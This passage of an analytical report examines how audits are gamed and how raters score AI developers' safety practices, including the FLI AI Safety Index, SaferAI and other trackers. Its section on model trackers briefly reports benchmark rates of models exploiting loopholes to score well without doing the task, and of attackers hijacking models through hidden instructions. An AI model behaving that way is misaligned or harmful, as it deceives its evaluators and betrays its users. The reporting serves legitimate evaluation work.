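Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked some of the plants under the usual system. The table compares the two groups across all pollutants, with approximate figures from the researchers' statistical model.

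| Share of readings within the legal limit | Auditors | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual arrangement | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed arrangement | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully where the reform applied, so the drop can't be due to better auditors.

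False reporting by auditors must account for most of the 29-point gap under the usual arrangement, because the gap was far smaller in the reformed group, where plants also knew their audit dates in advance. Managers could have caused some of the gap by switching on their filters for the day, so that the auditor's reading was correct but the surprise back-check found the usual pollution.

About six months after the last audits, pollution readings were also lower at the reformed plants than at the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduced it to 0.11 standard deviations.

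The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them stayed above the limit. This matches how the regulator punished violations. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up over 70% of its actions for readings more than ten times the limit, but fewer than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit. Truthful audits seem to have changed what plants did only where accurate readings were likely to bring severe penalties.

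The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend when the bonus began.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant, including some of what plants spent on cutting pollution, and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over time, for instance if the engineers doing the back-checks began to collude with auditors. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in 2015 to require that auditors be assigned randomly and their work double-checked.

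### Which auditors find more problems?

In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, cite the case as a reason to study auditors. They analysed 16,795 audits of factories in 66 countries, all done by one large auditing company for brands that bought from them. The audits found an average of 6.5 violations each of rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety.

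The researchers compared audits of the same factory over time, so permanent differences between factories could not affect the results.

| Feature of the audit | Violations found |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| One more training course for the team's most trained member | 2% more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | About 5% more |
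| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Unannounced visit | Slightly more, but possibly by chance |

More experienced teams also found more violations, although each extra year of experience added fewer. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference. One possible reason for the gender results is that many of the workers were women, and auditors told the researchers that female workers speak more openly to other women.

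Nobody repeated these audits, so a higher count might mean a more thorough auditor or a fussier one. The Gujarat study is therefore stronger evidence about honesty. The effect of who paid was also much smaller than the gap in Gujarat. Buyers usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory probably had less chance to choose a lenient auditor. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) recommends training auditors, rotating them and not letting the audited organisation pay them.

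Inspectors with no financial interest in the result can be inconsistent too. Ibanez and Toffel (2020) studied thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited more violations if the previous place they visited had been worse. Inspectors also cited 3.2% fewer violations with each successive inspection of the day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. A business that can choose its appointment could therefore improve its score without becoming safer by taking the last one of the day, which is a good reason for raters to set the timetable themselves.

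### What each safeguard stops, and what it costs

| Safeguard | Gaming it stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Auditors have to learn about an unfamiliar organisation |
| Pooled fees | Auditors softening reports to keep a client | Someone has to collect the money and set the right fee |
| Unannounced visits | Cleaning up only for the inspection | Wasted trips and absent managers |
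| Re-inspection of a sample | Invented or careless results | A second, independent team |
| Rotating indicators | Working only on the items that auditors will check | Scores are harder to compare between years |
| Outcome checks | Inflated figures and avoidance of difficult cases | Outside data, and long waits if accidents are rare |

*Random assignment* is easy where many auditors can do the job and each audit is simple. An airline or a bank takes longer to understand, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year in complex settings. Returning auditors have been found to report fewer violations, which is a reason to keep those terms short. But rotation alone does little. Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years at a plant, and its auditors still filed false reports, presumably because the plant also chose the next auditor.

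Pooled fees stop a plant from making payment depend on a good report. They also end competition on price, so the rater has to work out what a proper audit costs. Auditors will skimp if the fee is too low, and if it is generous but the rater doesn't check their work, they can keep the money they don't spend on the audit.

*Unannounced visits* suit restaurants, factories and other places whose routines an inspector can observe on any day. They work less well for management audits, because the auditor needs documents in advance and interviews with particular people. A rater could announce the interviews and keep the date of the site inspection secret. Evidence from supply chains doesn't show that surprise visits find many more violations, but that may be because factories have trouble hiding problems such as a missing fire exit even with notice.

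*Re-inspection* needs to cover only a sample. If a back-check costs as much as an audit, repeating one in five adds 20% to the bill. A single false report then has an 80% chance of escaping, so an auditor who cares only about money will still cheat unless the penalty is more than five times the gain. Habitual cheating is much riskier. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified all of its reports and each plant had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the engineers would visit at least one of them with a probability of:

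1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%

One mismatch might be innocent, since pollution varies from week to week, so a rater should look for a pattern before striking anyone off.

*Rotating indicators* means checking a different, undisclosed part of the list each time. If auditors examine a random half of the items, a neglected item has a 50% chance of going unchecked in one audit and a 25% chance of going unchecked in two. IATA does something similar when it hides each standard's priority from airlines. However, a score may rise just because auditors drew easier items. Checking a fixed core of items every time and rotating the rest can reduce this problem. No experiment appears to have tested how well this works.

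*Outcome checks* compare scores with results that the organisation doesn't control, such as complaints about nursing homes or the health of every heart patient. They can reveal gaming that nobody anticipated, because they don't depend on knowing how the organisation raised its score. They work best where harm is common enough to count. Harm is rare in aviation, so a rater of airlines has to rely more on checking the evidence behind the scores.

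## How are AI developers scored today?

People who score AI developers work from published documents and, in one scheme, a survey that companies fill in themselves. They can rarely check this information the way the engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's measurement, by repeating it at the same chimney.

Two non-profits publish detailed scores. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on a broad range of practices in its AI Safety Index. SaferAI scores only *safety frameworks*, the documents developers publish to explain how they will identify and limit severe risks from their models. Other raters look at whether companies keep particular promises, how much they disclose, or how their models behave in tests.

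### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, or domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, response to incidents, military use | B- |
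| Safety frameworks | 4 | Risk thresholds, responsibility for managing risk | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing the rules a model should follow, reporting incidents | B+ |

The Institute's staff gathered company documents, research papers, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company 35 questions about matters companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and financial ties to outside testers. Five of the nine companies replied. Staff arranged the evidence by domain and added a summary of the relevant Chinese rules so that reviewers wouldn't judge Chinese companies by American practices alone.

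Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies. Six are academics, and the seventh runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, and gave each company one letter per domain. The grading scales describe absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A. The Institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, and a plus or minus changes the number by 0.3). It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the company's overall score.

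Each domain therefore has a weight of one-sixth, or 16.7%. Indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so reviewers decide which matter most. The way the Institute divided up the checklist may still influence them. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so a reviewer who weighted all four equally would give whistleblowing 12.5% of the total score. Tests for dangerous abilities are one of six indicators in risk assessment and, if those were also weighted equally, would get 2.8%. The Institute keeps reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they used equal weights.

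| Company | Score | Grade | Points short of the next grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 0.04 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 0.02 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 0.29 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 0.38 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 0.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.13 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.23 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.37 |

The scorecard rounds down, so Anthropic gets a C+ although its 2.66 is much closer to a B-. The report's results section lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+ too, which would be right only if the Institute rounded to the nearest grade. One reviewer's opinion can change a letter grade. If five reviewers graded a domain and one had graded OpenAI a full letter higher, its overall score would have risen by 1 ÷ (5 reviewers × 6 domains), or about 0.03, which is enough for a C+ under either rule.

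The companies' ranking is more secure. It would take more than four changes of that size to close the gap between any two neighbouring companies except Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are practically tied. The other gaps are all at least 0.14.

All nine companies did badly on existential safety, and six failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind passed mainly because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers, though reviewers found that none had an explicit strategy. In risk assessment, no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help someone cause serious harm, and almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

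### What the Index can't check

The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". A company that exaggerates its precautions could therefore get a better grade than one that takes more care and says less. The Institute leaves some precautions out of the Index because there is too little public evidence to score them. For example, companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the Institute looks instead at how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks.

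Companies sometimes have outsiders test their models, which could partly make up for this. But reviewers noted that developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, offered testers payment, and that other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. The false reports in Gujarat are a good reason for the Institute's new survey questions about money and other ties, though they don't show that AI testers skew their results.

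The Institute lists other limits. Four of the nine indicators for current harms are benchmarks, which miss harms such as suicides that families have linked to chatbots. Safety culture is hard to document, so the Index may undervalue it. Reviewers' backgrounds affect their judgement, and their freedom to choose weights makes the grades less consistent.

Missing evidence makes the lowest grades especially hard to interpret, because readers can't tell from the letter alone whether a company has a bad record or a missing one. Leapfrog's hospital grades have the same problem. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed on governance. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Alibaba Cloud got a slightly better D-, although reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation there.

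Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey. This can lower their scores in two ways, because responding is an indicator and a company that doesn't respond also loses the chance to supply evidence. The Institute does mark on its scorecard which companies responded.

Mistral, a French company whose models anyone can download and modify, made a different complaint to the news agency AFP, saying that the Index's framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The complaint has some merit for individual indicators. For example, one measures whether a company stops users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard once users have their own copy. However, publishing a whistleblowing policy or a safety framework is no harder for an open developer than for a closed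 one. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey.

The Future of Life Institute publishes the Index about twice a year and lists earlier editions from November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. In early December 2026, the Institute's home page still featured the summer edition, so the current grades don't cover anything a company did after 3 June.

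### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks that followed against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The researchers work for SaferAI or did at the time of the research.

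The criteria fall into four groups, each with a weight of 25%:

- *Risk identification* covers how a company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm.
- *Risk analysis and evaluation* covers how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that it is near that limit.
- *Risk treatment* covers its precautions, such as security against theft and safeguards against misuse.
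- *Risk governance* covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process.

Within each group, the researchers weighted each criterion by how important they judged it to be. A few criteria can be met in more than one way. For example, a company with weak internal tests can still get full marks if it commissions strong ones from outside.

One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area. A company could express this as economic damage from cyberattacks, as deaths from chemical and biological weapons, or by describing a scenario. The researchers scored this on the same scale as the other criteria.

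| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with few details |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept. Their frameworks tend to use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition, so an outsider couldn't tell when a model had exceeded the accepted risk. The researchers also gave lower marks for phrases such as "we may consider" than for firm commitments.

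Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, followed by G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, was last with 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. The current version of their paper gives this score as 54% in the summary and 51% in the results. The difference comes entirely from the criteria for risk analysis and evaluation, where the equivalent score is 39% in the summary and 28% in the results. The 28% figure looks like an error, because it equals OpenAI's own score on those criteria and could be right only if practically no other company beat OpenAI on any of them. With either total, a typical company could roughly triple its score by matching its best competitor on each criterion.

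Companies could improve most in governance, where the median score is 20% but a company using the best existing practices would score 75%. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored nothing for internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, while three companies scored 25% and the median was zero. A company could copy these arrangements from a bank or an airline without waiting for new research. Finding risks that nobody has thought of yet is harder, and no framework scored above 10% for it.

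Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI depends on the weights. Anthropic scored 49% for governance and OpenAI scored 35%, but OpenAI did better on identifying and analysing risks. If governance had a weight of 19% and the other three groups shared the rest equally, the two companies would tie. The lead also depends on fine judgements, since raising one criterion of average weight from "partly addressed" to "moderately addressed" adds about 0.4 points. Three such changes to OpenAI's ratings could put it first.

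To limit this kind of inconsistency, two researchers each scored different criteria, and two more reviewed all the scores. The team revised the scores until few disagreements remained, so the process did not test how closely separate scorers agree. For each of the 780 scores, SaferAI publishes a quotation from the company's framework, SaferAI's reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company or critic can dispute a particular score. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but not each reviewer's grades.

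Anthropic scored 34% against a deliberately demanding standard, which the researchers drew from industries that have managed risk for decades, so the score doesn't mean that Anthropic takes a third of the precautions it should. The researchers didn't score an airline or a nuclear company on the same criteria, which would have shown how far even a mature industry falls short of 100%.

### Promises without proof

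SaferAI scores whether a framework contains a commitment, but can't tell whether the commitment is good. A company could get high marks for a clear danger threshold that is too high for any model ever to reach. It could also promise an outside audit and then hire an incompetent auditor.

A company might not keep its promises at all. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which committed in its framework to sharing test results. It then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A score can also be too low, because a company may take precautions that it doesn't write down. The researchers reply that developers ought to document such practices publicly. That is reasonable if the aim is to hold developers to account, but leaving out undocumented precautions makes the score less useful for predicting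 harm.

SaferAI's earlier rating system, described in *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, considered all of a company's public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models. It graded companies out of 5, and all of them fell far short of the 4 that marked "strong" risk management. SaferAI later narrowed the evidence to frameworks, partly because large companies publish more, which could have earned them points for volume, and partly because a paper may describe something a company did only once.

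Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on SaferAI's first ratings with the 65 criteria in July 2025. According to the Institute, SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so the paper's figures are based on older documents. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for a May 2025 version that the company replaced in February 2026.

### Other rubrics

Raters who start from less demanding standards produce much higher scores. In *AI safety policies*, from LCFI, a research centre in Cambridge, 15 researchers examined how well companies met 42 policies for advanced AI. No company met more than 82% of them. The researchers put their spreadsheet online so that readers could enter different marks and see how the totals changed. Neither the Index nor SaferAI's paper offers this in the same form.

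*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 indicators to score 16 companies on promises they made to the American government in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83.3%.

AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scores developers on many kinds of safety practice, from testing to research. He last updated it in September 2025. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023, measures how much developers disclose about their models rather than how safe their practices are. A developer that published a full account of poor precautions could score well on it.

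Two newer trackers score models instead of companies, so they are closer to product tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines five evaluations of whether a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. One of the five tests whether the model still refuses when users try common tricks to get round its refusals.

The other tracker, from the start-up Gray Swan, covers 17 benchmarks of how models behave as independent agents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, one benchmark measures how often a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another benchmark tests whether attackers can take control of a model by hiding instructions in the material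 it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time.

These tests don't depend on what a developer says, but a model's score can't be treated as a score for the company. Two of Google's models scored very differently on two kinds of danger, and neither result shows whether anyone at Google has the power to stop a release.

### Why the same company gets different scores

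Google DeepMind and Meta swap places depending on who is scoring them.

| Scheme | What it mainly scores | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's paper | Promises in the safety framework | 20% | 21% |
| AI Safety Index, frameworks domain | The same kind of promises, graded by reviewers | C | C- |
| AI Safety Index, overall | Promises, disclosure and some practice | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
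| AI Lab Watch | A wide range of safety practices | 20% | 5% |

Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes more explicitly than Google DeepMind's how a model could lead to a catastrophe, and commits in more detail to monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on optional wording. But a one-point difference is too small to mean much when the scores rest on so many judgements.

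The wider schemes also count what companies do outside their frameworks. Reviewers for the Index credited Google DeepMind with a strong record of safety research and good watermarks for AI-generated content. They marked Meta down for its record on children's safety and for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. SaferAI's paper covers none of this. Researchers who compared ESG ratings called this kind of difference "scope".

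OpenAI's scores vary even more, from 33% in SaferAI's paper to 83.3% for its White House promises. The first score measures its written plans against the standards of other dangerous industries, while the second measures its public conduct against what it had agreed to do. The two scores are consistent because a company can keep most of a modest set of promises and still have a weak plan.

SaferAI's paper and the Index also treat missing safety frameworks differently. SaferAI's paper leaves out companies that have no framework, including Mistral, which had promised one in Seoul. Cohere, which published a framework, has the lowest score in the paper. The Index gives Mistral an F for not having a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud don't have one either, but they get a D- because reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams and signing general commitments. xAI has published a framework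 and gets a D, only one step higher.

Which of these scores to use depends on the question. A regulator drafting a law on safety frameworks can learn a lot from SaferAI's criteria, whereas a business that wants to know whether a model will leak its data needs a test of that model. An insurer couldn't use either score to estimate how likely a developer is to cause a serious accident, since none of these raters has shown that its scores predict one.

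### How independent are the raters?

The Index and SaferAI's ratings rely partly on the same evidence. For its safety frameworks domain, the Institute uses SaferAI's four groups of criteria as its indicators, and SaferAI also gave the Institute the evidence behind its ratings. The Institute's reviewers still do their own grading. They ranked the five companies that appear in both schemes in the same order as SaferAI, except that Google DeepMind and Meta were reversed. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because the reviewers might never have seen a commitment that SaferAI overlooked. The Index also uses AI Lab Watch's record of safety research in its existential safety domain, so the three schemes are not three independent assessments.

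A more serious objection is that, on one indicator, the Institute scores companies on whether they agree with its own campaign. In October 2025 it backed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable. Whether a company has endorsed this statement is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. But a developer could be extremely careful and still oppose a ban, and endorsing one discloses nothing about its precautions.

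The effect on the results is probably small. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally and gave Anthropic nothing for the statement, removing that indicator would raise Anthropic's information sharing score from at least 3.3 to at least 3.7 and its total by about 0.06. That would lift it from a C+ to a B-, because its total is just below the cutoff. OpenAI would rise to a C+ in the same way. The companies would stay in the same order, except perhaps for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

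The Institute's priorities matter more in its choice of domains. It gives existential safety a sixth of the total, citing researchers and governance experts who consider planning for it urgent, although it acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address the subject. Removing the domain would raise Anthropic's score to about 2.9, a B-, and again leave the order unchanged apart from the same possible exception. Readers who don't share the Institute's concerns can therefore still use the ranking, but they have reason to be more cautious about the Institute's claim that even the best companies are far from adequate.

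The Institute's closest reply, in its account of its method, is that the reviewers, not the Institute, assign the grades. It says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and any of them could give the superintelligence statement no weight. This is a real safeguard, but the Institute still picks the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence. Some reviewers also have strong public views. On the Index's web page, for instance, David Krueger of the University of Montreal calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". He may be right, and a firm opinion is not a financial conflict. Still, the grades would persuade more people if the panel included someone who thought the companies' plans were broadly sensible and the Institute published how far the reviewers disagreed.

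SaferAI has a more direct tie to G42, whose framework it helped to write and then scored. G42 came third overall and second for governance, ahead of OpenAI. The researchers disclose the tie, and readers can check their reasoning for each mark. But even if the scoring is honest, a company that gets drafting help from its rater has an advantage, because the rater knows what earns marks. Having someone outside SaferAI score G42's framework would show whether it would get similar marks from another rater.

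Gray Swan has developed 12 new safety benchmarks with the chip maker Nvidia, which also makes AI models. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica. An Nvidia model did worst in Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time, so there is no sign that the partnership softened that result.

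## Have AI developers changed their practice after being scored?

Since the first AI Safety Index appeared in December 2024, several companies have made changes its raters asked for. For example, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy, and Meta began answering the Index's survey. But new laws, press reports and earlier promises also gave companies reasons to act. Over the same period, four leading developers weakened their promises to stop work on models that became too dangerous.

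### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The table shows the overall scores from all four editions, beginning with the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). An A is worth 4.0.

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
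| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| *Surveys answered* | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

Six companies appear in every edition. Their average score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then to 1.74, before falling to 1.63. Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions, only Meta raised its score.

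The largest rise in the average came between the first two editions, when the Future of Life Institute also made its biggest changes to the Index. OpenAI gained 0.78 points, and roughly half of that came from one domain, now called information sharing, where its grade rose from D- to B. Only one of the domain's five original items, on whether leaders speak openly about extreme risks, clearly carried over. The Institute moved lobbying to another domain and added items such as publishing the rules a model should follow. Much of OpenAI's gain could therefore reflect changes to the Index rather than to the company's practice.

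DeepSeek's score nearly tripled between July and December 2025, then more than halved. For the December edition, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers its first summary of Chinese regulations, and the reviewers praised Chinese firms for practices that the law required. The summary may explain the rise better than any change at DeepSeek, but it can't explain the later fall, because reviewers had a similar summary in 2026.

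### How OpenAI went from a C+ to a C

OpenAI's grade fell in July 2026 because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. A single reviewer's opinion of one domain could cause a drop of that size.

The panel had also changed, with two of the eight reviewers leaving and a new one joining. If five reviewers graded every domain, and one was replaced by someone who graded OpenAI a third of a letter lower throughout, the company's score would fall by 0.06, twice the actual drop, without any change in its practice.

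The Future of Life Institute also added two indicators, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. Both are in the current harms domain, where OpenAI's grade went up, so they probably didn't cause the drop.

| Domain | OpenAI, Dec 2025 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | D | D+ |
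| Governance and accountability | C+ | C |
| Information sharing | B | B- |

OpenAI overtook Anthropic for first place in risk assessment, even though OpenAI's grade fell. Anthropic's grade fell too, from a B to a C+. Both companies may have tested their models less thoroughly, or the reviewers may have expected more because the models had become more powerful. The grades alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

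A rough calculation shows how large a change has to be before it means much. Suppose that five reviewers grade each domain and that their grades typically differ from the average by half a point. If these differences are independent, the overall score has a standard error of:

0.5 ÷ √(5 × 6) ≈ 0.09

Two panels grading identical evidence could then easily differ by up to about 0.25 points. Between December 2025 and July 2026, only the scores of xAI and DeepSeek changed by more than that, and both fell. The true margin could be narrower, since most reviewers sat on both panels, or wider if a reviewer who distrusts a company marks it down in every domain.

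Four reviewers have served on every panel: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell. The Institute could publish the trend in just these four reviewers' grades without revealing who gave which grade. This would remove the effect of new panel members, but not the effect of changes in the indicators.

### SaferAI and the Transparency Index

SaferAI's ratings have also changed in ways that make them hard to compare. Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in October 2024, but Meta was slightly ahead by July 2025, Semafor reported. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores both fell between the two rounds, and Meta published its first safety framework in that period. Siméon Campos, who runs SaferAI, said that writing a plan down at all was a big step for many companies.

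SaferAI narrowed its evidence to safety frameworks between the two rounds, although Semafor describes them as the same analysis. That change would lower the score of a company such as Google DeepMind, which does a lot of safety research but makes few firm promises. Google DeepMind responded that the new score left out some of its safety work. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, after the leading developers had revised their frameworks.

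The average score in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. The researchers collected public information themselves for the first round, but asked developers to submit reports for the second. On average, the developers then disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators, which is good evidence that developers will reveal more when a rater asks them. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because Stanford's team had changed the indicators and scored several companies for the first time.

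### Answering the rater's questions

The clearest response to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is that more leading companies now answer its survey. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu AI answered it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta instead pointed the institute to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project. OpenAI answered in the next edition, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the one after that, and Meta in 2026.

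These companies probably wouldn't have filled in the Index's survey if the Index didn't exist, but they may also have had other reasons for changing their minds. The Institute cut the survey from 85 questions to 34 after the first edition, so answering took less work. In December 2025 the Institute advised Meta to complete the survey, and Meta did so the following spring. But Meta had also reorganised its leadership, and reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI.

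Answering the survey also raises a company's score directly. In the first edition, companies that did not engage with the survey lost a third of a letter grade in one domain, or about 0.05 points overall. Later editions have scored participation as an indicator. If a company starts answering but changes nothing else, its higher score fits the definition of gaming, although its answers may help outsiders find problems.

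Companies that answer frankly can also draw criticism. OpenAI was the only company to explain how external testing of a model relates to its own staff's use of it. It said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of "broad internal use", and the Future of Life Institute then advised it to assess the risks earlier. Companies that did not explain this avoided that criticism.

xAI went the other way. It had answered the first three surveys but not the fourth. Its information sharing grade fell from a C to a D, which accounts for about a third of the drop in its overall score. The bad publicity that comes with a poor grade was evidently not enough to keep xAI in the survey. Its grades had already drawn attention in December 2025, when Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, named xAI in the headline among the companies with the worst grades.

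### Whistleblowing policies

In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the Index that had published its full whistleblowing policy. It did so only after reporters revealed that the policy contained very restrictive clauses against criticising the company, and the Future of Life Institute attributed the publication to this reporting. The Institute then advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs.

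By the December edition, Anthropic had shared details of its policy with the Future of Life Institute and promised to release a public version soon. It had published the policy by the 2026 edition. This order of events is consistent with the Index having influenced Anthropic, and the request was specific and easy to meet. The Institute lists the promise as progress but doesn't claim to have caused it.

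California's SB 53 is another possible cause. The state adopted this law on advanced AI in September 2025, between the Institute's request and Anthropic's promise. It protects employees who report serious risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. Anthropic had supported the law and would have had to review its arrangements anyway. But the law doesn't explain why Anthropic went further and published its policy. The Index may have contributed to that decision, and so may OpenAI's example.

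The other three companies had not published a full policy by June 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Even the best policies had large gaps. They covered where to report a concern, but the leading companies scored at or near zero on matters such as how to investigate it. Reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud had treated whistleblowers in ways that did not match their policies.

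### First safety frameworks

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks when the first Index came out. Meta and xAI had at least a draft by July 2025, and by December the Future of Life Institute had praised both for publishing formal versions. But all six companies in the first Index had promised a framework at the Seoul summit, before it was published. The Index may have served as a reminder, but Meta and xAI already had a reason to publish.

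Regulation is an even more obvious alternative explanation for the later revisions. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks "as US/EU compliance deadlines near". SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the EU's code of practice describes how companies can meet their duties under European law. A company preparing for these rules would produce much of what counts towards its Index score.

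In its July 2025 Index, the Future of Life Institute advised Zhipu AI and DeepSeek to publish a framework, and neither had done so a year later. It also made four requests for whistleblowing policies, and got only one of the six documents it had asked for. The Institute asked every company for a first concrete plan to control the very advanced AI that company hoped to build, but in 2026 reviewers still found no explicit strategy, even at the three best companies.

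### Practices that companies dropped

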